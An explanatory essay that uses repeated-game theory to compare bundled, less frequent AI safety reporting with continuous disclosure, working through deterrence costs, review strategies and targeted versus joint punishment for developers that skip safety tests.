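# Whether less frequent, bundled safety reporting can sustain more cooperation than continuous disclosure

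## What is being compared, and why more transparency seems better

In AI safety reporting, companies that build advanced AI systems tell outsiders how they test those systems, what risks they found and what went wrong. Much of it depends on promises. A developer promises to run costly safety tests before it releases a model, and customers, rival developers and governments decide how far to rely on that promise. They rarely see the testing itself, so they judge by related evidence, such as a published evaluation or a fault that came to light. In the simplest case, they can put pressure on the developer only by withdrawing trust. Customers stop buying, rivals stop keeping similar promises of their own, and governments stop accepting voluntary commitments.

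In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, but had not done so for its latest models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. A missing report breaks a promise to publish, but it doesn't show whether the company skipped the assessment or did it and withheld the results.

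When such evidence is noisy and the parties are patient, releasing it to the audience late and in bundles can support more cooperation than releasing it immediately. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) proved this using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most people would expect earlier release to be better.

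### The promise as a repeated game

Keeping a safety promise takes money and possibly time. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) say the costs include data collection, system testing, research into social effects and the possible loss of a first-mover advantage (the benefit of reaching the market first). They grant that being first may bring no advantage, in which case the temptation to cut corners is weaker. Where the advantage exists, two developers that have made the same promise can face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both break it than if both keep it.

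Suppose, for illustration, that the monthly payoffs in millions of dollars are these, with the developer's payoff first and the rival's second:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| **Developer skips tests** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

Testing counts as cooperation here because it means keeping a costly safety promise when the developer would gain in the short run by breaking it. Skipping the tests is defection, and it earns the developer 5 more whether or not its rival tests. If the two companies met only once, trust would not help. A developer that assigns probability p to its rival testing expects 15p − 5 from testing and 15p from skipping, so it skips at every value of p.

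When the interaction is repeated, the rival can respond to a breach. A trigger strategy is a rule of cooperating until specified evidence appears and then withdrawing cooperation. If the rival tests for as long as the developer does and stops for good after one breach, skipping the tests brings the developer 15 this month and nothing afterwards, while testing brings 10 every month. Which is better depends on the developer's discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to a payoff one period later. A more patient developer has a δ closer to 1. An endless stream of 10 a month is worth 10/(1 − δ), which is at least 15 whenever δ is at least 1/3. For other payoffs, the threshold is the gain from defecting divided by the sum of that gain and the cooperative payoff. If skipping the tests earned an extra 40 instead of an extra 5, δ would have to be at least 0.8.

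The same scheme applies to customers, except that they have no tests of their own to skip. Economists study this situation as the trust game, which *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes as effectively a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. Under the trigger strategy, the customer punishes the developer by no longer buying, and the developer's calculation is unchanged.

All of this assumes that the audience sees what the developer did, which theorists call perfect monitoring. Askell and colleagues list this among the simplifications in their own analysis, since in practice it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement. The realistic case is imperfect monitoring, in which others see only noisy evidence of conduct, called signals, so a careful developer can look careless and vice versa. Suppose a developer that runs its tests still has a reportable fault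 in one month out of ten, and one that skips them has a fault in three months out of ten. A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the signal is after defection (skipping the tests) than after cooperation (running them). It is 3 for a month with a fault and about 0.78 for a clean month. A fault is therefore evidence of defection but not proof, and one clean month is only weak evidence of cooperation.

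Trigger strategies now sometimes punish developers that cooperated. If the audience withdraws its trust at the first fault, a developer that never skipped a test has a 72 per cent chance of losing that trust within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). The payoff lost to such mistaken punishments is the deterrence cost. Forgiveness reduces it, and Askell and colleagues recommend some forgiveness because a single misreading can start a spiral of distrust. But an audience that forgives faults also forgives some that came from skipped tests, which makes defection more attractive. A reporting schedule should therefore be judged by how much deterrence it provides for a given number of mistaken punishments.

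### Three ways of reporting less often

"Reporting less often" can mean measuring less often, releasing the same measurements later, or releasing summaries in place of details. These changes affect the evidence in very different ways.

Measuring less often means that some evidence is never produced. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between model evaluations under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (first published in 2023), from three months to six. It had finished its latest round three days late, and it explained that the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. *On the Value of Information Structures in Stochastic Games* (Kim and Obara, 2023) offers some theoretical support for that trade. It compares a mediocre signal that arrives every period with a better one that arrives only half the time. Very patient players can sustain at least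 as much cooperation with the better, rarer signal, because they can wait for it and attach a heavier penalty to it. For less patient players this may fail, since no available penalty may be heavy enough to make up for a small chance of detection. The paper's rare signal also arrives at random, whereas a developer that schedules its evaluations for March and September knows in advance which months nobody will measure.

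Bundling means collecting every signal but releasing the signals of several periods together, at the end of a block, whereas continuous disclosure means releasing each signal as soon as it arises. With monthly measurements, for example, the audience might receive the results for January to June together at the end of June. By the first of July, it has the same evidence under either arrangement. The 1991 theorem on reporting covers only this change in timing, so a company cannot use it to justify halving its testing.

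Summarising permanently removes detail, but how much information is lost depends on the summary. If the developer behaved the same way throughout the half-year, the total number of faults is as informative about its conduct as the six monthly records. On the figures above, two faults in six months are 3.3 times more likely if the developer skipped its tests, whichever months they occurred in. A bare statement that safeguards remained adequate is far less informative. If the developer can change its conduct from month to month, even the total leaves out useful information, because two faults just before a product launch suggest different conduct from two faults scattered over the half-year.

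AI developers issue three main kinds of safety report. An incident notice reports a single serious event and is due within hours or days. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, discusses one such event, the breach of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A periodic risk report is a scheduled account of a developer's risks and safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. A framework review reassesses the developer's published safety policy on a schedule, usually once a year.

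A periodic risk report can involve all three changes at once if the company ran fewer tests, held the results for months and published its conclusions without the data. An argument for delaying results doesn't justify running fewer tests or leaving out the data.

### The case for continuous disclosure

Take perfect monitoring first, with one modification. A breach is certain to come to light, but only after a lag of t years. Write π for what the developer earns each year by cooperating and g for the extra it earns each year by defecting, and let it discount the future at a yearly rate r, so that a dollar t years away is worth e^(−rt) today. Cooperating for ever is worth π/r. A developer that defects collects π + g a year until the news arrives and nothing from then on, which is worth (π + g)(1 − e^(−rt))/r. The factor 1/r cancels, and cooperation survives only if

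(π + g) × (1 − e^(−rt)) ≤ π.

The left-hand side is zero when the lag, t, is zero and rises with t, while the right-hand side is constant. A longer lag therefore always makes cooperation harder to sustain, and the expression contains no offsetting benefit. Solving for t gives the longest lag at which cooperation can be sustained, (1/r) × ln(1 + π/g).

The longest tolerable lag depends heavily on the payoffs and the discount rate. With the payoffs in the table, where π is twice g, and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the limit is about eleven years. But if the gain from skipping tests is four times the cooperative payoff, as it might be in a race to release first, and the developer discounts at 50 per cent a year because it doubts that today's market will last, the limit falls to a little over five months. Monthly disclosure would then deter this developer from skipping tests, but half-yearly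 reports would be too infrequent.

Only the product of r and t enters the condition, so halving the reporting lag helps exactly as much as halving the discount rate. Pearce and colleagues make the broader point that under perfect monitoring, a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions and a shorter reporting lag are all equivalent. Their theorem describes how this equivalence fails when the evidence is noisy.

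The condition also leaves out part of the case for fast reporting, because it covers only the developer's incentives. People keep using the system while a report is delayed. Askell and colleagues object to waiting for failures to show up after release because some of them could be irreversible or catastrophic. Delay also hurts other developers, who can't learn from an incident until they hear about it. GovAI notes that investigations of recent incidents, though limited, identified concrete lessons for building safer systems.

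A model built for AI also suggests that more transparency is better. Bashir and colleagues model a population of users and a population of developers who interact over many rounds, with successful strategies spreading by imitation. Developers are safe or unsafe. Users can adopt without checking, refuse to adopt, or check on the developer, which slightly lowers their own payoff, and stop adopting after a breach. Some of those who check do so less and less as they come to trust the developer. Suppose that adoption is worth 4 a round to a developer, safety reduces this by 1, there is no fine, and the game lasts ten rounds. A safe developer averages 3 a round. An unsafe developer facing a user who checks every round earns 4 once and then loses the user, for an average of 0.4. If the results of the checks arrived so late that the user left only after eight rounds, the unsafe developer would average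 3.2, more than the safe one.

The populations in the model settle into one of three long-run states: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that nearly everyone adopts, and safe systems in wide use. The safe state requires both penalties that exceed the extra cost of safety and checks cheap enough for users to make at least occasionally. Bashir and colleagues read this as formal support for transparency, and within the model it is. But the model assumes perfect monitoring, since a user who pays for a check always learns the truth, so it has the same limits as the perfect-monitoring argument. The finding that occasional checks can be enough is about how often to measure, not whether to delay the results.

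The best-known theorem on the subject suggests that the case for disclosure holds even when signals are noisy. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed that the set of equilibrium payoffs expands when the quality of the signal improves in the sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. One signal is better than another in Blackwell's sense only if adding noise to it could produce the worse one. For example, a monthly fault record is better than a copy in which a careless clerk has altered entries at random. Kim and Obara restate the result for public signals and any fixed discount factor, so it does not depend on the players being extremely patient.

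The theorem should hold because parties with the clean record can always add noise to it themselves, by rolling dice in public and agreeing to treat some of the faults as clean months. They can therefore sustain with the clean record whatever they could sustain with the noisy one. The range of possible outcomes expands in both directions, though. A blog post on Kandori's paper, *Information in Repeated Games* (2005), notes that in a standard model of price-fixing firms, less noise makes the best symmetric equilibrium better and the harshest symmetric punishment harsher. The theorem describes which outcomes become possible, not which one the parties reach.

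This is a strong argument against summarising. A summary computed from the monthly records can lose information but cannot add any, so publishing it instead of the records, on the same date, cannot help the parties sustain more cooperation. The same is true of a schedule that drops some measurements at random without improving the rest.

Kandori's result does not settle the question of timing. Every signal in that comparison arrives at the end of the period it concerns, before anyone chooses again. Bundled and continuous disclosure deliver the same signals, so neither set is a noisier copy of the other. They differ in what the parties know when they act between February and June. The dice do not help here. If a developer and its customers read about a fault in January, they can agree to disregard it until June, but the developer cannot choose its conduct in February as though it had never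 read about the fault. If it concludes that the half-year is already lost, it may stop paying for tests.

Kim and Obara therefore treat work on the trade-off between patience and monitoring quality, including the 1991 paper, as a separate line of research from Kandori's. They also cite models outside his conditions in which better information does harm. In Kloosterman's model, players see each other's actions perfectly but receive a public signal about the next state of the market before they act. A more accurate signal can shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, firms observe one another only through private signals, and greater market transparency can make collusion harder.

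## How bundling lowers the cost of deterrence: the 1991 theorem

Kandori's theorem compares records that arrive on the same dates, whereas Pearce and colleagues kept the record the same and changed when it arrives. They studied a partnership, a repeated game in which the players share a result that depends partly on their conduct and partly on luck, so a bad result doesn't show who caused it. Two developers that have both promised to run safety tests are in this position if outsiders see only whether the industry had a bad month. The only possible punishment is a joint one, which lowers everyone's payoff. In the developers' case, trust in both companies collapses, neither has a reason to go on testing, and both earn nothing from then on.

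The theorem is about how large the deterrence cost must be, given that some of these punishments will fall on developers that kept their promises.

### The cost when every signal comes out at once

As before, π is the payoff from cooperating and g is the extra gain from defecting, but both are now monthly. A month ends in a failure with probability p if both test, and with a higher probability q if one skips. The likelihood ratio of a failure is l = q/p. The worked example uses π = 10, g = 4, p = 0.5 and q = 0.75, so l = 1.5. A failure in this example has to be a common event, such as an evaluation score below target.

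Suppose each failure brings the developer a penalty with an expected value of P. Skipping the tests raises the chance of a failure by 0.25, so the penalty deters skipping only if 0.25 × P is at least 4, which means P must be at least 16. But a developer that tests faithfully still has a failure every other month on average. Even at the minimum penalty, it loses an average of 0.5 × 16 = 8 a month and keeps only 2 of the 10 it could have earned.

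The general formula takes only a few more lines. The parties impose the penalty by ending cooperation for good, with some probability α, after a failure. Write v for the developer's average monthly payoff over the whole relationship. This month's earnings count for 1 − δ of that average and the future for δ, so

v = (1 − δ)π + δ(1 − αp)v.

Defecting once gains (1 − δ)g now and loses δα(q − p)v later. Since every mistaken punishment is a pure loss, the parties want the smallest α that still deters, which is the one that makes these two amounts equal. Then δαpv, the average loss to mistaken punishment, equals (1 − δ)g/(l − 1). Putting this into the first equation and dividing by 1 − δ gives

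v = π − g/(l − 1).

The last term is the deterrence cost, and it does not depend on the discount factor. A smaller α is enough to deter a more patient developer (about 0.42 at a discount factor of 0.95, and 0.08 at 0.99), but each punishment then destroys a future that the developer values more, and the two effects cancel exactly. The scheme works only if the developer is patient enough, but patience beyond that point recovers none of the lost 8.

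More elaborate punishments don't help either, as long as they treat the two developers alike and depend only on the published record. Let V be the best average payoff any such scheme can deliver. After a clean month the future can be worth at most V, and after a failure it must be worth less than V by some amount L. To deter defection, δ(q − p)L must be at least (1 − δ)g, while a cooperating developer loses δpL on average. By the same arithmetic as before, V cannot exceed π − g/(l − 1), whether L comes from a permanent breakdown, a six-month suspension or anything else.

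Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, derive a similar bound for the game in their laboratory experiment. Cooperation pays each player 15, defection adds 5, and a bad signal is twice as likely after a defection, so the formula gives 10 each. They prove that no equilibrium based on the public record gives the pair more than 20 in total, even if it treats the two players differently.

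The formula also implies that cooperation is worth something only if l is greater than 1 + g/π, which is 1.4 in the example. If failures are only 1.3 times as likely after a defection as after cooperation, monthly disclosure can't sustain any cooperation between these two developers, however patient they are.

### One punishment that deters several defections

Suppose the audience instead receives the results for two months together and punishes only if both months were failures. If both developers test, two failures in a row have a probability of 0.25. If one developer skips its tests in either month, the probability rises to 0.375. For that increase of 0.125 to produce an expected loss of 4, the penalty must be 32, twice as large as before. A developer that tests incurs the penalty in a quarter of all two-month blocks, so it loses an average of 8 per block, or 4 a month, and now keeps 6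 out of 10.

Bundling reduces the loss to innocent parties because the same threatened penalty deters defection in both the first and second months. Monthly disclosure required a separate penalty for each month, and innocent parties lost 8 from each one. Under bundling, they lose 8 only once.

A developer that skips the tests in both months still faces only one penalty, but it would lose more than it gains. It would gain 8, while the chance of two failures would rise from 0.25 to 0.5625, adding 0.3125 × 32 = 10 to its expected loss. The second defection adds more to the expected loss than the first because it multiplies a probability that the first has already raised. In general, k defections in a block multiply the chance of punishment by l to the power k, while the gain grows at most in proportion to k. So a penalty large enough to deter one defection deters any number of them.

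For a block of t months the steps are the same as for one. The parties end cooperation with probability α if all t months were failures, and otherwise start a new block. This gives

v = (1 − δᵗ)π + δᵗ(1 − αpᵗ)v.

The most tempting time to defect is the first month, when the gain comes soonest and the punishment is furthest away. Deterring that defection requires δᵗαpᵗ(l − 1)v to equal (1 − δ)g, and substituting gives

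v = π − [(1 − δ)/(1 − δᵗ)] × g/(l − 1).

For one month, the fraction in square brackets is 1, so the formula matches the earlier one. As δ approaches 1, the fraction approaches 1/t, so very patient parties bear only 1/t of the original deterrence cost and can bring it as close to zero as they like with long enough blocks. This is Proposition 6 of the paper by Pearce and colleagues. With the weak evidence described above, where l is 1.3 and monthly disclosure fails completely, two-month blocks would let patient developers keep 3.3 out of 10, and three-month blocks would let them keep 5.6.

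Bundling stops the audience from reacting to weak evidence, though it makes the audience no better at telling a careful developer from a careless one in any given month. The argument requires that the developer, like the audience, not know the running record during the block. One clean month rules out punishment for the rest of the block, so a developer who knew about it could be careless until the block ended without being punished.

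### How much patience a longer block needs

Each month added to the block doubles the penalty in the example, and there is a limit to how large a penalty can be. The worst the parties can do is to end cooperation with certainty, which sets α equal to 1. A block of t months is workable only if that is enough:

(1 − δ) × [g/(l − 1)] × [1/(1 − δᵗ) + 1/(δp)ᵗ] ≤ π.

The second fraction in the brackets is the problem because it grows exponentially with t. The last column shows the smallest δ that satisfies the condition.

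| Months in block | Penalty needed | Payoff when very patient | Lowest workable discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 32 | 6.0 | 0.866 |
| 3 | 64 | 7.3 | 0.915 |
| 4 | 128 | 8.0 | 0.950 |

Two-month blocks yield three times the payoff of monthly disclosure and require slightly less patience. Although the penalty is twice as large, it is easier to impose because the developer stands to lose three times as much, 6 a month instead of 2. Monthly disclosure wastes so much of the value of cooperation that the developer has little left to lose. From three months on, the penalty keeps doubling while the payoff rises by less and less, so cooperation requires more patience.

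The payoff rises with the block length t, so for a given degree of patience the best block is the longest one that still deters skipped tests. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, or about 11 per cent a year, that is six months, and the developer keeps 8.6. With a seventh month, an unbroken run of failures would be so unlikely that even permanently ending cooperation after every such run would not deter a single skipped test. The best length grows slowly with patience, reaching ten months at a discount factor of 0.999.

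The failures in this example are common, but serious faults in AI systems may not be. At the fault rates from the earlier illustration, 0.1 a month with testing and 0.3 without, a fault is much stronger evidence of skipped testing, and monthly disclosure already lets the developer keep 8 out of 10. Bundling raises that to 9 for two-month blocks, 9.3 for three and 9.5 for four, but the patience required rises much faster. Monthly disclosure works at any discount factor above 0.714, while two-month blocks need 0.959, three-month blocks 0.995 and four-month blocks about 0.9995.

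The four-month figure seems unrealistic for any company. The chance of four faults in a row is one in 10,000 if the developer tests throughout, and three in 10,000 if it skips testing once. For that difference to create an expected loss of 4, the penalty must be 20,000, or about 175 years' worth of cooperation. A monthly discount factor of 0.9995 means that the developer discounts the future by around half a per cent a year. At the more ordinary 0.99, the longest workable block is two months, which raises the payoff from 8 to 9.

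Under the theorem, bundling can therefore lower the cost of deterrence most when individual signals are frequent and weak. When faults are rare and informative, there is less of that cost to reduce, and a rule that acts only after an unbroken run of faults can hardly reduce it at all.

### Counting failures against a threshold

Much of this difficulty comes from the punishment rule, and another rule could avoid it. Punishing only after an unbroken run of failures makes the proof short. It also wastes the fewest punishments per unit of deterrence, because one defection raises the probability of such a run by a larger factor than that of any other event in the block. But nearly everything else in the record has no effect, so a developer with eleven faults in twelve months would go unpunished.

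Evdokimov and Rahman show how extreme this becomes in a game where each period lasts 0.15 seconds and a bad signal has a probability of one quarter when both players cooperate. If players saw the signals in blocks of 20 periods, or three seconds, and punished only if all 20 were bad, they would have to expect the game to last more than 1,000 years to sustain cooperation. Evdokimov and Rahman's alternative is to punish when more than half the signals in a block are bad. With the same payoffs and block length, that rule can sustain cooperation if players expect the game to last about 40 seconds.

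The same change makes longer blocks workable in the rare-fault example. Suppose the audience receives twelve monthly results at the end of the year and punishes if they show four or more faults. A developer that tests all year has four or more faults in 2.6 per cent of years. Skipping the tests in one month raises this to 4.0 per cent, and skipping them all year raises it to 51 per cent. The penalty needed to deter one month's defection is now about 280, equal to about 30 months of cooperation, down from centuries.

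| Rule for rare faults | Payoff when very patient | Lowest workable discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Any fault, reported monthly | 8.0 | 0.714 |
| Two faults in two months | 9.0 | 0.959 |
| Four faults in four months | 9.5 | 0.9995 |
| At least three in twelve months | 9.1 | 0.949 |
| At least four in twelve months | 9.4 | 0.975 |
| At least five in twelve months | 9.5 | 0.993 |

A trigger of three faults in a year gives a slightly higher payoff than two in two months and requires less patience. Five in a year is likewise better than four in four months on both counts. Monthly disclosure still requires the least patience. None of these schemes can deter a developer that discounts the future by half every month, perhaps because it expects to be overtaken, and only monthly disclosure can deter one with a monthly discount factor of 0.8.

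Rules of this kind are older than the 1991 theorem. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, studied a principal who hires an agent and sees only whether each period ended in success or failure. In what he called a review strategy, the principal pays a constant reward for R periods and then counts the successes. If the agent has met its quota, a new review begins. If it hasn't, both sides fall back on the less efficient behaviour they would choose in a single encounter, and they start again after a set number of periods proportional to R.

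To allow for bad luck, Radner sets the quota at the number of successes expected from an honest agent, minus a margin of error that grows with R. The margin must grow faster than the square root of R, because random variation in the count grows at that rate, but slower than R itself, or the agent could shirk in a fixed share of the periods and still pass. Suppose an honest agent succeeds nine times in ten and the margin is 0.3 × R^0.75. In a review of 100 periods, the margin is about 9.5 successes, and Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a total strays far from its average, shows that an honest agent fails at most one review in ten. In a review of 10,000 periods, the margin is 300, which is proportionally three times tighter, and an honest agent fails at most one review in 100. Longer reviews therefore reduce both the honest agent's risk of failing and the margin as a share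 of the review. Radner uses this to prove that patient parties can get as close as they like to full efficiency, even though the agent sees its own successes as they occur and may coast once it has met the quota.

Thresholds become indispensable when conduct can change very often. Rahman (2014), in *The Dilemma of the Cypress and the Oak Tree*, points out that the 1991 scoring rule fails in that case. When a month contains thousands of moments, each with its own barely informative signal, an unbroken run of bad signals almost never happens, and no finite penalty can make up for that. Rahman instead uses a mediator, a neutral party that gives each player private recommendations and keeps a secret score for each over a block of fixed calendar length. The score has no tendency to rise or fall if the player follows the recommendations, and drifts down otherwise. At the end of the block, the mediator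 publishes everything, and any player whose score is below a cut-off incurs a penalty.

His cut-off moves away from zero in proportion to the length of the block, while the random part of the score grows only with the square root of that length, so an obedient player becomes less likely to fall below the cut-off as the block gets longer. He sets the cut-off at the lowest expected score that disobedience could produce, because this guarantees that a penalty that deters one deviation also deters any combination of them, as in the two-month example. He chose this cut-off to keep the derivation transparent, and leaves open which cut-off is best.

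A cut-off can again be too lenient. In a block of 100 signals from the game described above, cooperating players expect 25 bad ones, and a cut-off of 50 is almost six standard deviations above that. One defection hardly changes the chance of exceeding it, so the parties would need a lower cut-off or much more patience. According to *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025), the best review pools signals from a number of periods on the order of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. That is something like 100 periods when δ is 0.99 and 20 when it is 0.95.

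The argument depends on how likely a single period's signal is to decide whether the player passes. Each signal carries less weight in a longer block, and with a more distant cut-off, fewer outcomes are close enough for one signal to matter. The cut-off can therefore lie only a modest number of standard deviations from the average, and that number grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Raising δ from 0.99 to 0.9999, a hundredfold increase in patience by this measure, multiplies the number by only about 1.4. These are orders of magnitude, too rough for a regulator to use in choosing a specific month. They suggest that as patience increases, the block should be able to lengthen much faster under a threshold rule than under the unbroken-run rule, where a tenfold increase in patience lengthened it from six months to ten.

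### More players and more ways to defect

Pearce and colleagues extend the result from two developers with one way of breaking the promise to any finite number of players and actions, provided that the signals can distinguish cooperation from defection in a specific sense. Each way a single player could depart from the agreement produces a probability distribution over the possible signals. No weighted average of these distributions can equal the distribution produced when everyone cooperates.

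When the condition holds, the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees that the signals can be scored so that every departure by any player raises the expected score. The players can convert these scores into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities, and draw lots to decide whether each month counts as a failure. Every departure then makes a failure more likely, and the argument about unbroken runs applies as before. The punishment must still be an outcome that the players would sustain on their own and that leaves all of them worse off.

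The condition can fail when two departures from honest conduct change the record in opposite directions. Suppose a developer can skip its tests, which raises the monthly chance of a reported fault from 0.5 to 0.75, or discourage its users from reporting faults, which lowers the chance to 0.25. An audience that knew which departure to look for could eventually detect it. But if the developer chooses between the two at random with equal odds each month, the chance of a reported fault is 0.5, the same as under honest conduct. Punishing reported faults deters skipping tests but encourages discouraging reports, and punishing clean months does the reverse. If both departures benefit the developer in the short run, no reporting schedule can solve this, because the problem lies in what the parties measure. They would have to add a signal that separates the two departures, such as an independent count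 of user complaints.

The extension also assumes a fixed number of players who are patient enough, and how patient they must be may depend heavily on the size of the group. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies large groups with separate noise in the evidence about each member. It shows that cooperation is impossible if the monitoring system's information capacity per player is much smaller than the discount rate. A single industry-wide fault count covering dozens of developers could run into this limit, and changing its release date would not help.

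### How long conduct stays fixed

The 1991 paper has another result, about how long players must stick to a choice, and readers often confuse the two. Pearce and colleagues found that with noisy evidence, a lower interest rate still always helps cooperation, as it does under perfect monitoring, but shortening the interval between decisions or the reporting lag harms it once the interest rate is small.

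In the earlier example with common failures and two-month blocks, suppose that the developer sets its testing budget once per block and can't change it in between. It must then skip the tests in both months or in neither. Skipping gains it 8 and raises the chance of two failures from 0.25 to 0.5625, so the penalty needs to be only 25.6, compared with 32 when the developer could choose each month. The deterrence cost falls to 3.2 a month, and the developer keeps 6.8 a month instead of 6. With four-month blocks it would keep 9.0 instead of 8. The longer commitment helps because the developer can defect only by skipping the tests for the whole block, which leaves clearer evidence than skipping them for one month.

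Slow reactions have the same effect, up to a point. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that if the players in their game could change course only every other period, the best they could achieve would rise from 10 each to about 13.3. They add that the effect reverses if actions stay fixed for long enough, because a defector then gains for too long before anyone can respond.

The 1988 version of the paper by Pearce and colleagues concludes that shortening the interval between decisions can destroy all incentives for cooperation if reports follow each decision at once. One way this can happen is that the likelihood ratio falls too low. Under the formula for immediate disclosure, cooperation is worth something only if that ratio is greater than 1 + g/π. If a month's evidence consists of thirty daily readings, each reading may be only slightly likelier to be bad after a day's defection than after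 a day's cooperation. A ratio of 1.5 for the month could easily become 1.1 for a day, below the 1.4 that the example requires, and daily reports would then sustain no cooperation.

For AI developers, the result about reporting is the more useful of the two, because a regulator can decide when a company must publish its test results but would find it hard to stop the company from changing how carefully it tests from week to week.

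## How the result depends on who can be punished and what kind of news arrives

In the 1991 theorem, deterrence lowers the developers' combined payoff because every punishment makes customers lose trust in both developers at once. Customers who can tell the developers apart can instead leave the suspected one for the other. This is a targeted punishment, meaning one that moves payoff from the suspected party to others. Even if the suspicion is wrong, one developer gains what the other loses, so their combined payoff does not fall.

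### Moving customers from one developer to the other

In the earlier example with common failures, cooperation earns 10 a month, skipping the tests gains 4, and skipping raises the monthly chance of a failure from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose each developer now has its own published record, and each time it has a failure, it loses customers worth 16 in future earnings to its rival, which is just enough to deter skipping. If both developers test, each loses an average of 8 a month from its own failures and gains 8 from its rival's. Each therefore keeps the full 10 on average without any delay in reporting, compared with 2 under joint punishment with monthly disclosure.

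In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved a general version of this for noisy public evidence. A folk theorem shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own. Their theorem's central condition is that one player's deviation never produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as another's.

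Separate records for the two developers meet this condition, because skipping tests at one developer changes only that developer's record. A single industry-wide count does not, because a bad month becomes more likely by the same amount whichever developer skipped tests. The evidence need not include developers' names. If one developer sold mainly coding tools and the other mainly chatbots, failure counts broken down by product type would help show who had skipped tests, but an anonymised state report that gave only a total would not.

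Fudenberg and Levine (2005) point out in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that the condition is purely qualitative. For very patient players, it doesn't matter how informative the signals are. If skipping the tests raised the chance of a failure only from 0.5 to 0.55, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, and joint punishment under monthly disclosure would sustain no cooperation. Under targeted punishment, customers worth 80 would have to move to the other developer after each failure. Each developer would lose an average of 40 a month from its own failures and gain 40 from the other's, so both would still keep 10.

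Noisier evidence requires more patience. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, a permanent move of customers worth 0.16 a month has a present value of 16. With the stronger evidence, luck redistributes customers slowly, and after 100 months the amount moved has a standard deviation of about 1.1 a month, out of 10, compared with 5.7 for the weaker evidence. At a discount factor of 0.9, even the stronger evidence requires a move of 1.8 a month after each failure, and luck can ruin one of the developers within a year or two. A developer with few customers left has little to lose, so the threat of losing more no longer deters it. Some loss therefore remains at any discount factor below 1, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) note in *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*.

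### When a scandal hurts the whole industry

The arithmetic above assumes that customers are worth as much to the rival as to the developer they left. If switching destroys a quarter of their value, each developer loses 2 a month and keeps 8. If the customers stop using AI products altogether, each developer again keeps 2.

A scandal can do more damage than that. If a failure at one developer makes both lose the same value in customers, each loses customers through its rival's bad luck as well as its own. The average loss is then 16 a month, which is more than cooperation earns. This might happen if both products rely on the same component, if customers can't judge how the products differ, or if a government responds by restricting everyone.

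Knowing who failed is also not enough if the developer has no comparable rival. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, one long-lived firm sells to a succession of customers who each buy only once. Everyone knows whose product failed, but the firm never gains customers from a rival's failure. The formula for joint punishment therefore gives the firm's best payoff, which is 2 in the example.

The closest formal model of an industry whose firms look alike to customers comes from research on cartels, where cooperation means keeping prices high at customers' expense. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) models two firms that sell identical goods and choose how much to produce. A low market price suggests that a firm overproduced, but it doesn't show which one because the goods are identical. If noisy news arrives continuously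 and the firms can respond to it quickly, they cannot sustain any collusion, even if they can pay each other compensation.

Evidence about individual firms gives a cartel more ways to punish cheating. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2004), in *Collusion under Monitoring of Sales*, studied firms that can see one another's sales but not prices, as in the lysine and vitamins cartels. They found that symmetric punishments, which fall on all firms equally, could not sustain any collusion here, so they turned to asymmetric ones.

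### Accidents and discoveries

The impossibility result for identical goods also depends on news arriving continuously, without sudden events. Only some evidence loses its value when the parties receive it in very short instalments.

Pearce and colleagues studied events that arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Bad news, such as an accident, arrives more often after defection, and good news, such as a discovery, arrives more often under cooperation. They asked what happens under joint punishment when players can act and react increasingly often while the event rates stay the same.

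Suppose accidents occur at a rate of 0.1 a month if the developers test and 0.3 if one of them skips, and that the developers decide every day whether to test. A developer gains about 0.13 by skipping for a day, but this raises that day's chance of an accident from 0.33 to 1 per cent, so the penalty for an accident must be about 20 to deter skipping. Developers that test still incur the penalty roughly one day in 300, which reduces each one's payoff by 2 a month, to 8. Hourly reporting would leave them with the same payoff, because an accident is three times as likely when a developer skips, however short the interval.

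In the good-news case, the rates are reversed. Outside testers confirm that a safeguard has stopped a real attack 0.3 times a month if the developers test, and 0.1 times if one of them skips. The only evidence of skipping is a day without such a confirmation. The penalty must again be about 20, but developers that test now incur it on 99 days out of 100. They would lose about 20 a day while earning a third of a unit, so cooperation is impossible. Fudenberg and Levine found the same contrast for their single firm. As the time between decisions shrinks, cooperation remains possible with bad news but not with good news.

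Bundling can fix this. A block without any discoveries is a run of bad signals, so the 1991 formula for blocks applies. If the developers decide monthly, a month without a discovery is only 1.22 times as likely after defection as after cooperation, which is too little for monthly disclosure to sustain any cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.99, the longest workable block is twelve months, and each developer keeps 8.4. As before, this assumes that the developers don't learn of the discoveries during the year.

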